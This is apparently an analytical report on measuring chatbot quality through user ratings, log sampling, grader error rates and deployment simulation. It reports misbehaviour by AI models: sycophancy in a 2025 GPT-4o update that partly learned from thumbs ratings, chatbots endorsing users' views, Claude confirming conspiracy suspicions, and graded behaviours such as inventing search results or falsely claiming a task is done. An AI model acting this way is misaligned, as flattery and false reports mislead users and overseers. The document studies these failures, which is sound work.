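Many people ignore leaderboards and try a model on their own work, a practice known as vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users. Most had vibe-tested a model (82%) and had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested (86%). When asked how they judged answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. The researchers also studied 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums and videos. They concluded that people personalise both what they ask and how they judge the reply.

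They then imitated this with coding problems and four invented users. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might phrase it, and other models judged the answers by that user's priorities. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won automatically. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, on one of the two benchmarks.

| Invented user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
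|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

With the original prompts, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B 3% of the time for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer on the same problems. GPT-5.1 tended to give a brief solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its work like a tutor. Once the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won most comparisons. The neutral rewording had little effect, so the change came from the personal details or the requests that went with them.

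The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Itzhak and colleagues wrote the user descriptions and language models judged the answers. Six graduate students largely agreed with the automated judges on the original prompts, but agreement was low on a small sample of personalised prompts, so the jump from 3% to 77% may partly reflect the judge models' preferences. The difference between the beginner and the advanced developer on the original prompts is better supported, and it is enough to show how two people can read the same answers and rank the models in opposite orders.

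## Users' ratings of their own conversations

A user who rates their own conversation can say whether the answer served its purpose, which a vote between two answers doesn't show. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a polite email declining a wedding invitation, and it writes a gracious one that mentions a prior engagement. A grader would probably pass the email, but the user can't send it because the couple know she is free that weekend.

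Most chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A company or researcher can also ask users to rate a random sample of their own conversations, or invite them to report any conversation they choose. These methods differ in how much the user has to explain and in who selects the conversations.

### Thumbs, prompts and volunteered reports

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect, but few users give them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. Over nine weeks, 372 programmers had about 6,300 conversations and rated something in about 120 of them, or 2%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant, or 0.16%.

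Pressing a rating button interrupts the user's work and brings no immediate benefit. The user may also not know which button to press. *Feedback by Design* (2026) identifies difficulty in verifying an answer as one of four barriers to feedback, along with problems of common ground, communication and informativeness. When researchers added features to a chatbot to help users overcome these barriers, users gave more feedback, and more specific feedback, than they did with ordinary ChatGPT.

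Companies can also look for signs of satisfaction in users' follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of each one. It labelled about 7% of all turns negative and about 1% positive, while users gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6%. The labels matched human readers' judgements in 75% of a sample, so they are usable but rough. Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 cases in which users repeated their question and 4,773 in which they rephrased it. These signs are far more common than dislikes but harder to interpret, since someone may ask for a poem twice because the first one was good.

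With prompted ratings, the developer selects a sample of conversations, perhaps one in every 500, and asks the users how they went. Some people who would never rate a conversation unasked will answer, though many will dismiss the request. Volunteered reports can include much more detail, such as what the person was trying to do and why the answer fell short, but they come from people who had a reason to write one.

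### How a 10% failure rate can look like 31%

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 conversations fail, and that users rate 8% of the failures and 2% of the successes. That gives 80 ratings of failures and 180 of successes. Failures make up about 31% of the ratings (80 of 260), roughly three times the true rate of 10%. Even if every rating is accurate, the sample is skewed because users were four times as likely to rate a conversation that went badly.

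If $f$ is the true failure rate, $r_F$ the share of failures that users report and $r_S$ the share of successes that they report, then the failure rate among the reports, $f'$, satisfies

$$\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{r_F}{r_S}$$

In the example, the true odds of failure are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, so failures make up 31% of the ratings. This share depends only on the ratio of the two reporting rates, so it would stay the same if everyone reported twice as often. Ratings can also be biased toward successes. For example, a product that asks for a rating only after the user has typed "thanks" will collect mostly good ones.

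Now suppose the company picks 1,000 conversations at random and asks about each. As before, 100 have failed. If 40% of the users whose conversations failed reply, and 30% of the others do, the company gets 40 reports of failure and 270 of success. The measured failure rate is 12.9%, much closer to the true rate of 10%, because users whose conversations failed are now 1.33 times as likely to report as the others, down from 4 times.

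The true failure rate in this sample could still be anywhere from 4%, if all 690 people who didn't reply had good conversations, to 73%, if they all had bad ones. Narrowing this range from the replies requires some assumption about the people who didn't reply. For the 260 volunteered reports out of 10,000 conversations, the range is 0.8% to 98.2%.

### MonitrLLM

Ojewale and colleagues built MonitrLLM, a browser extension for ChatGPT, to collect users' reasons as well as their ratings. Its form has five fields: a description of the interaction, its purpose, how it went, a link to the conversation and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The link lets the researchers retrieve the whole transcript and read it alongside the user's account.

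In a two-week pilot, 26 students at a university in the northeastern United States used ChatGPT as they normally would. The researchers encouraged them to report at least one conversation a day and entered them in a raffle for gift cards. The students submitted 206 reports, but some links had stopped working, which left 194 usable ones from 25 students. Two researchers coded every conversation independently and then settled their disagreements. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that it hadn't met the student's goal.

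Users rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, yet 23.1% of the conversations failed. Only about 12 conversations got a 1 or a 2, so at least 33 of the 45 failures got a 3 or higher, and a company that looked only for low ratings would have missed those.

| What went wrong | Conversations | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misread the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Student dissatisfied, cause unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
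| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual error or invented detail | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or missing capability | 1 | 4.00 |
| Missing or inadequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |
| No failure observed | 149 | 4.54 |

Some of these failures were apparent only from the students' notes. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, and nothing in the transcript marked it as a failure. The student noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time, including some citations. Another student asked for 25 reputable sources and found four of them useful. An expert grader could have checked whether the 25 sources existed, but not how many suited the student's project. A complaint that some writing "still sounded very AI" is also hard to predict from a transcript, since another student might have been happy with the same text.

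Conversations with at least one follow-up prompt failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, compared with 3.12 for the rest. Many of these students were trying to repair a bad answer, although companies sometimes treat long conversations as a sign of engagement. In the Google logs, conversations with negative sentiment were similarly longer, averaging about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. However, users also have more chances to express any sentiment in a long conversation.

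The difference between 30.0% and 12.0% is about three standard errors if the conversations are independent. They aren't fully independent, because 25 students supplied all of them and one student with a difficult coding project could affect both figures. A follow-up also doesn't reliably show that a particular conversation failed. 70% of the conversations with follow-ups succeeded, and a student may ask another question because the first answer was interesting.

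Letting students choose what to submit creates the larger uncertainty. By the formula above, the true failure rate was about 13% if students were twice as likely to submit a failure as a success, and about 38% if they were twice as likely to submit a success. The pilot data are not enough to tell which is closer. The researchers also asked students not to submit sensitive or private conversations, which probably removed many about health and relationships. Ojewale and colleagues describe the 23.1% as a rate among conversations that stood out to the students, not among all their conversations.

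Selective reporting could bias even the comparison between long and short conversations. Students might report a quick factual question only when the answer impressed them, which would make the 12.0% too low. A random sample of the same students' conversations would have helped.

### Errors users can't see

Users can't report an error they haven't noticed. A student who puts an invented citation into an essay without checking it will report a success, so the seven factual errors reported in the pilot are a minimum. Students also rated those seven conversations higher on average than the ones in which ChatGPT misread the request. This could be chance with so few cases, but Ojewale and colleagues plausibly suggest that students often noticed only part of the error.

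Users also sometimes rate correct answers badly. Nam and colleagues point out that a correct answer may annoy a programmer who doesn't understand it. If a chatbot correctly says that a plan won't work, the user may give it a thumbs-down only because they hoped the plan would work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery is a different problem, because users may notice it and like it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

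Before the release, the updated model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests of mathematics, coding, personality and other qualities, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Users seemed to like the update, judging by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

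The update also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, as a reward signal, which is a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Because thumbs-up counts were also one of the measures OpenAI used to test the model, a model that had learned to flatter would tend to do well on that measure.

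*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That may be right, but OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no figures from the A/B test. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or whether users would still have liked the update after a month.

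The episode is also weaker evidence for expert testers than it first appears. They were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about every update, their unease does little to help OpenAI decide which ones to stop. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the release, and by the end of that weekend it had decided something was wrong. Users' judgments may have become more useful in the days after the small test, as many more people tried the model.

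OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. Volunteers who like trying new models may differ from other users, but they can explain what bothers them instead of only clicking thumbs-down.

### Experiments with flattering answers

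The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, but *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of flattery by assigning it at random. The researchers first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

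In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what some participants had done, but not the rest. Those who were endorsed came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

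Participants nonetheless preferred the sycophantic answers, rating them roughly 9% to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. In the live chats, the difference in rated quality was about half a point out of seven. Developers running an A/B test with thousands of users would easily detect this modest difference and count it as an improvement.

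The study compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism instead of a taste for flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" answers as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to build. Under either explanation, a company that trains on ratings ends up rewarding agreement.

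It is also hard to tell how much flattery worsened people's judgement in the live chats, because the researchers had only one side of each conflict and some participants may have been in the right. The other two experiments used scenarios in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so the added confidence there was more clearly misplaced. But those participants had to imagine themselves in someone else's dispute.

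People reading someone else's conversation can miss this kind of agreement too. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had a GPT-5.6 model answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. As a friend, the model more often endorsed the writer's account of events and did less to suggest other ways of seeing them. As a therapist, it did the reverse. When two clinically trained raters agreed that an answer contained such an endorsement, a majority of lay raters spotted it only 60% of the time. The lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's answers about equally helpful.

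These raters hadn't written the posts, so the result is only indirect evidence about users. The person who wrote the post has more reason to welcome agreement, but may also know that the boss they are complaining about did break a promise. Clinicians can recognise that an answer endorses the complaint without knowing whether the complaint is justified.

### High ratings for potentially harmful conversations

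Some harm appears only after the user has rated the answer. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower users, that is, lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own or act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that they were the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users seemed to send unchanged.

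Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. The most common severe form was severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in software development. These rates measure potential rather than actual harm, because transcripts seldom show what people did afterwards. Signs that users had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations.

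Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether they involved distorted beliefs, value judgements taken from Claude or actions handed over to it. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more highly than coding sessions.

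Ratings were also above average when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some of these users had sent a message Claude drafted and came back to say it "wasn't me". Users seem to have marked Claude down for harm only when they recognised it.

The method partly creates that contrast, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give low ratings. Someone who regretted the message a month later but never reopened the chat would have left the thumbs-up in place. It is also unknown how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Some people who asked for a ready-made message may have had good reason to be pleased with it.

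Favoring highly rated answers doesn't necessarily make a model worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training and learn largely from people's choices. On 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of such answers. So the training process didn't simply reproduce the bias in users' thumbs ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

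Selection can also complicate trends in the thumbs data. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude or its users may have changed, but the rise could also reflect a change in which conversations people rate. If newer models make fewer plain mistakes, people have less reason to press thumbs-down over failed code, and personal conversations will make up more of the feedback even if they are no more common. Sharma and colleagues consider this explanation among several and don't attribute the rise to any one of them.

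### What users notice and graders miss

Users are much better at judging whether a chatbot understood them and how much effort it took to get a usable answer. In the MonitrLLM pilot, 25 of the 45 failures were misread requests or repeated attempts that made no progress, and students gave these the lowest ratings. One student stopped a coding session because continuing was too much work. A grader who saw only the transcript might have assumed that the last suggestion solved the problem.

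Language models grade most large samples of conversations, but they are often poor at recognising users' dissatisfaction. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether users had given positive or negative feedback in 2,000 conversations, split evenly between the two. All 26 leaned towards predicting positive feedback. GPT-5.2 detected the most negative feedback, at 65.1%, while DeepSeek V3 detected only 11.6%. A judge the researchers trained on users' feedback reached 72.4%.

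Users may be wrong in some of these disagreements, since people also dislike correct answers. But verbosity was the most common problem in the negative cases, and users are good judges of whether an answer was too long for them. When the researchers told five of the models to work out what kind of user was asking before judging the answer, accuracy rose by about 4.5 points on average. This fits the idea that the models were missing information about the user, though the gain was modest.

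A user's answer to "How satisfied were you?" combines their view of the facts, the tone and the result in one number. A rating form would be more informative if it asked about things users know, such as whether the chatbot understood the request, how often they had to correct it and whether they used the answer. Graders with access to reliable sources can then check the facts.

Prompting users for ratings at random would solve part of the selection problem. Ojewale and colleagues propose adding a mode to MonitrLLM that captures a random fraction of conversations, so that researchers can compare their failure rate with the rate in volunteered reports. In the earlier example, a rate of 10% in the random sample and 31% in the reports would mean that users report failures about four times as readily as successes. An evaluator could use that ratio to correct the next month's reports, which are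 easier to collect. The correction would be wrong if the ratio changed, for instance because the company moved the feedback button, so the evaluator would need to repeat the random sample from time to time.

Asking users at random to rate their conversations does not help them spot an invented citation or mark down an answer that flatters them. Asking again a week later would identify some of the advice that users came to regret, but it would miss false claims they still believed, because they would probably give those conversations another good rating.

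## Random samples of conversation logs read by graders

Even a randomly timed rating prompt collects ratings only from users who choose to reply. An evaluator with access to the logs can instead draw conversations at random, have people or models label each one by a written rule, and report how common each label is. If the grader catches an invented citation, it counts as a failure even though it pleased the student. In the earlier notation, this estimates $V(P,S,G)$, with real requests and the real product but a grader in place of the user.

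The evaluator first has to decide whether to sample messages or whole conversations. A single message may be unclear by itself, such as "10 more" from someone who has just asked for activities to do with teenagers. Chatterji and colleagues labelled single ChatGPT messages, so they showed the grader up to ten earlier messages as context. They drew about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each, which made a message in a long conversation less likely to be picked than one in a short conversation. This could bias a failure rate, since long conversations went wrong more often in the MonitrLLM pilot.

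### Logs that companies hold

Nobody on the ChatGPT study's research team read users' messages. A program removed personal details, and a small GPT-5 model then assigned the labels. The sample left out banned accounts, people who gave their age as under 18, and conversations that users had deleted, among others. These gaps may matter little when estimating how much of ChatGPT's use is writing, but they matter far more when studying dangerous requests, because a company bans some of the people who make them.

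Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, Anthropic's system for studying Claude conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private information. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title. Clio then discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes clusters that still contain private details. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

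The size threshold protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't identify an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic drops the threshold and can trace results back to accounts, so it can look for rare cases that its published statistics leave out.

### Public and donated conversations

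Outsiders seldom get company logs, so many use WildChat. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Their chatbot used OpenAI's models but differed from ChatGPT. For example, it had no accounts, so it couldn't remember a user from one visit to the next.

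In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million conversations with 25 models, held on the website that ran Chatbot Arena. Nearly half were with Vicuna-13B. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models.

People can also donate their own conversations. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that records chats on several websites and uploads them after 24 hours unless the user deletes them. The extension had few users at the time, and most of the 2.3 million conversations in the ShareLM collection come from older datasets. These include WildChat, so pooling ShareLM with WildChat would count the same conversations twice.

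| Source | How users agreed | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT logs (Chatterji and colleagues) | Did not opt out of training on their messages | Under-18s, logged-out users, business and education plans, deleted chats, banned accounts |
| Claude logs (Tamkin and colleagues) | Under Anthropic's privacy policy | Business and API customers, small clusters |
| WildChat (Zhao and colleagues) | Accepted two consent notices | People unwilling to have their chats published, personal details |
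| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | Accepted the website's terms of use | Many everyday users, conversations found to contain personal details |
| ShareLM extension (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Installed it and accepted its terms | Chats that users delete or pause recording for, sensitive matters |

The choice of collection can greatly change a measured rate. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation filter on several collections. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT, an older collection whose contributors had clicked a button to share each conversation. People are unlikely to share a request for pornography, while WildChat's anonymity may have attracted such requests. None of the three figures is a good estimate of the rate for ChatGPT.

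Some of the traffic may not come from people having conversations. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in batches. A later and larger release of WildChat has huge spikes in the number of daily conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of them. A random sample from a month with such a spike would mostly reflect whatever caused the spike.

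### A 63% failure rate in WildChat

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) removed non-English conversations, immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial requests from WildChat, then randomly sampled 100,000 of the remaining conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 63% of the sample as failures. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong.

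The ChatGPT study gives a much more favorable impression. One of its classifiers labeled interactions good or bad based on satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message, and by July 2025 it labeled more than four times as many good as bad. The studies differ in their products and dates, but also in their rules for judging conversations. A classifier that relies on users' reactions will miss most failures of the kind that Potts and Sudhof counted.

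The 63% figure also calls for caution. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly, and most conversations in the sample had only one user message. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe and gets a good one also leaves after one message, so the grader has to judge from the answer alone whether the user was satisfied.

Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the transcripts, their kappa for failures was 0.62. It rose to 0.84 when they read a short report listing signals that three models had found in the conversation, such as a user's frustration. Potts and Sudhof chose the second method because agreement was higher. But both graders were reading the same report, so they had less to disagree about, and a mistake in it could mislead both. A few hundred conversations labelled independently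 by people would be a better check.

### Workers' survey answers and company logs

Logs can also give a misleading picture of what people use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared logs with a survey of about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They took the ten most important tasks for each worker's occupation from O*NET, a US database of jobs. The workers then said which of these tasks they did and which they used generative AI for.

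Bick and colleagues used the answers to calculate each task's share of all AI-assisted work. They compared these shares with ones derived from company logs, using O*NET's 332 intermediate task categories. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of shares rose and fell together exactly.

| Logs | Correlation with survey | Correlation of rank order | Correlation with 37 broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
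| ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The logs hardly agreed better with each other, with correlations from 0.08 (Claude and Copilot) to 0.38 (ChatGPT and Claude).

A few categories cause most of the disagreement. "Edit written materials or documents" makes up 15.1% of use in the ChatGPT logs and 0.1% in the survey, and it accounts for half of the squared difference between them. Only 2.4% of workers have an occupation for which O*NET lists that task. O*NET classifies a lawyer's editing of a contract as drafting legal documents, so a lawyer taking the survey answers a question about drafting. The grader sees a request to tidy up some paragraphs, with nothing to show that a lawyer sent it, and classifies it as editing.

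Both labels are reasonable, so a correlation of 0.11 is weak evidence that workers misreport what they do. The rank correlations are higher because they give less weight to a few very large categories. Using broader categories also raises the correlation, though much less for Copilot, so the labels can't fully explain the disagreement. The dates also differ, since the Claude data came out in March 2025, before the survey began asking about tasks.

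The two methods also count different things. In the logs, a task's share of chats is proportional to

$$\text{share of all work} \times \text{share of that work done with AI} \times \text{chats per use}$$

Suppose task A is 10% of all work, people use AI for 20% of it, and each use takes one chat. Task B is 2% of all work, people use AI for half of it, and each use takes five chats. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B, so B has two and a half times as many chats as A. But the survey counts a worker's use of AI for a task once, however many chats it takes, so A would appear twice as common as B in the survey.

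The survey misses tasks outside each worker's top ten and depends on what people remember. The logs exclude people who don't use the product and usually don't include the user's occupation. The ChatGPT and Claude studies also left out employers' accounts, where much of the work may happen. The survey is better for finding out which workers use AI, while the logs are better for finding out what people type and how the product responds.

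### No failures in 1,000 conversations

Suppose graders read 1,000 random conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For a sample of $n$,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 conversations the bound is 0.3%, or about one in 330.

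A failure in 0.3% of exchanges would mean nearly 8 million failures a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans, which received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, graders would have to find no failures in about 300,000 conversations. Cost need not be an obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, and at that rate 300,000 would cost about $150.

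The rule holds only if the conversations are independent. If 300,000 conversations come from 10,000 heavy users, they provide much less evidence about failures that depend on the user than 300,000 independent conversations would. The bound also applies only to the traffic that the evaluator sampled, which excludes deleted chats. Finally, the grader must catch every failure. If it catches only 90% of them, the bound for 1,000 conversations rises to 0.33%.

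False alarms are a bigger problem. A grader that correctly clears 99.5% of good conversations will still flag about 1,500 out of 300,000, even if all of them are good.

### When most flags are false alarms

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 100 real failures. A grader that catches 90% of failures and clears 99.5% of the other conversations will flag about 90 conversations correctly and about 500 wrongly. The total of about 590 flags is 0.59% of the sample, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flags are correct.

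Epidemiologists face the same problem with tests for rare diseases. If they know how often a test errs, they can use the Rogan-Gladen correction. Call the share of real failures that the grader catches its sensitivity ($Se$), and the share of good conversations that it clears its specificity ($Sp$). If the true prevalence is $\pi$, the share of conversations flagged is

$$q = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

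Solving for $\pi$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.005895 + 0.995 - 1}{0.9 + 0.995 - 1} = 0.001$$

This recovers the true 0.1%, but only because we know the exact error rates in this example. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the estimate more than doubles to 0.21%. If they believe it is 99.4%, the estimate is −0.01%, which is impossible. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives 0.11%.

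Estimating the specificity precisely takes a great deal of labelling. Suppose people check 2,000 good conversations and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten. The estimated specificity is 99.5%, with a 95% interval from about 99.1% to 99.8%. At the lower end, false alarms alone would produce more flags than the grader raised, so the data are compatible with no failures. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 percentage points would take about 500,000 good conversations. The correction works much better for common behaviours. If the true prevalence were 30%, mistakenly assuming a specificity of 99.4% would change the estimate only to 29.9%.

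A grader's error rates may also differ between collections of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged some job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, so they would raise more false alarms on a site popular with gamers. Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human judgement on WildChat because no one was allowed to read the ChatGPT messages. This is a reasonable compromise for broad topics, but a small difference between WildChat and ChatGPT conversations could ruin the estimate for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

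Real graders also miss a good deal. Zhao and colleagues ran two automated toxicity detectors on WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of user messages and the other 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers checked examples of the messages that only one detector had flagged, they found that most were toxic. Each detector therefore missed many toxic messages, and the true rate was probably closer to the 10.46% that at least one of them flagged.

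The simplest remedy is to have people read the flagged conversations. In the example, they would read 590 and discard about 500 false positives, after which the specificity hardly matters. They would still need to check some unflagged conversations for missed failures, and statistical methods can combine these human labels with automated ones. But this requires permission to read users' conversations, and a study designed like the ChatGPT one doesn't allow anyone to read them.

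### What happened before and after the chat

Even a perfect reader of transcripts would often have to guess what the user wanted. A WildChat user who wrote "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" might have wanted a fair price, a list of likely repairs or the opening of a short story, and an answer that suits one of these purposes fails the others. The ChatGPT study's written rule for identifying work gives "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a message that is probably not part of someone's job. This is a sensible guess, but a dermatologist writing a leaflet could send the same message. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly observe the user's intention.

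Bad intentions are just as hard to see. Someone planning a fraud can ask one company's product for a letter and another company's product for a list of addresses, and graders reading either company's logs will see nothing odd.

Conversation logs also don't record what users do outside the conversation. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models often named a relevant condition, but the participant then wrote down something else. A grader who read only the transcripts would have passed many of those conversations. A log can show that a chatbot told someone on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, but not whether they had already taken it.

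The students' notes that Ojewale and colleagues collected fill some of these gaps. A company could also ask the users in a random sample what they wanted and what they did with the answer, but would need their consent to link the replies to their conversations.

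## Replaying real conversations with a new model

Logs show how a product behaves only after people have used it. To test a new model before release, a company can use the many real requests it already has. It gives the model a past conversation, lets it write the next reply and grades the result. The inputs come from live use, but the company can repeat the test as easily as a benchmark.

Benchmarks such as ArenaHard and WildBench already used real users' prompts, taken from Chatbot Arena and WildChat respectively. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that benchmarks built from WildChat use small sets of difficult prompts chosen to bring out particular behaviours. Difficult prompts help to separate good models from very good ones, but the failure rate on them doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. Deployment simulation,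 which Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, uses a random sample instead.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose ChatGPT runs on model Y and OpenAI wants to release model X. Researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation through the chosen message and discard everything after it, starting with Y's reply. X then writes a new reply in a setting that imitates ChatGPT.

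Next, an automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add anything important to their list and freeze the graders' written instructions for each behaviour. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of new replies that its grader flags. If OpenAI releases X, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

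Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the share of flagged replies when X answers messages from Y's users, and $r(X)$ the share in live use of X. The method uses $r(X \to Y)$ to estimate $r(X)$. Freezing the graders stops anyone from rewording them afterwards to make a poor forecast look better. But if a grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, the two rates can match and both be wrong, so researchers have to check separately whether its flags are correct.

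### Forecasts for the GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concerned honesty, such as inventing the results of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

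The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective, so GPT-5.4 was the main test. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. But OpenAI didn't have these forecasts when it decided to release the model.

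They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to guess that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

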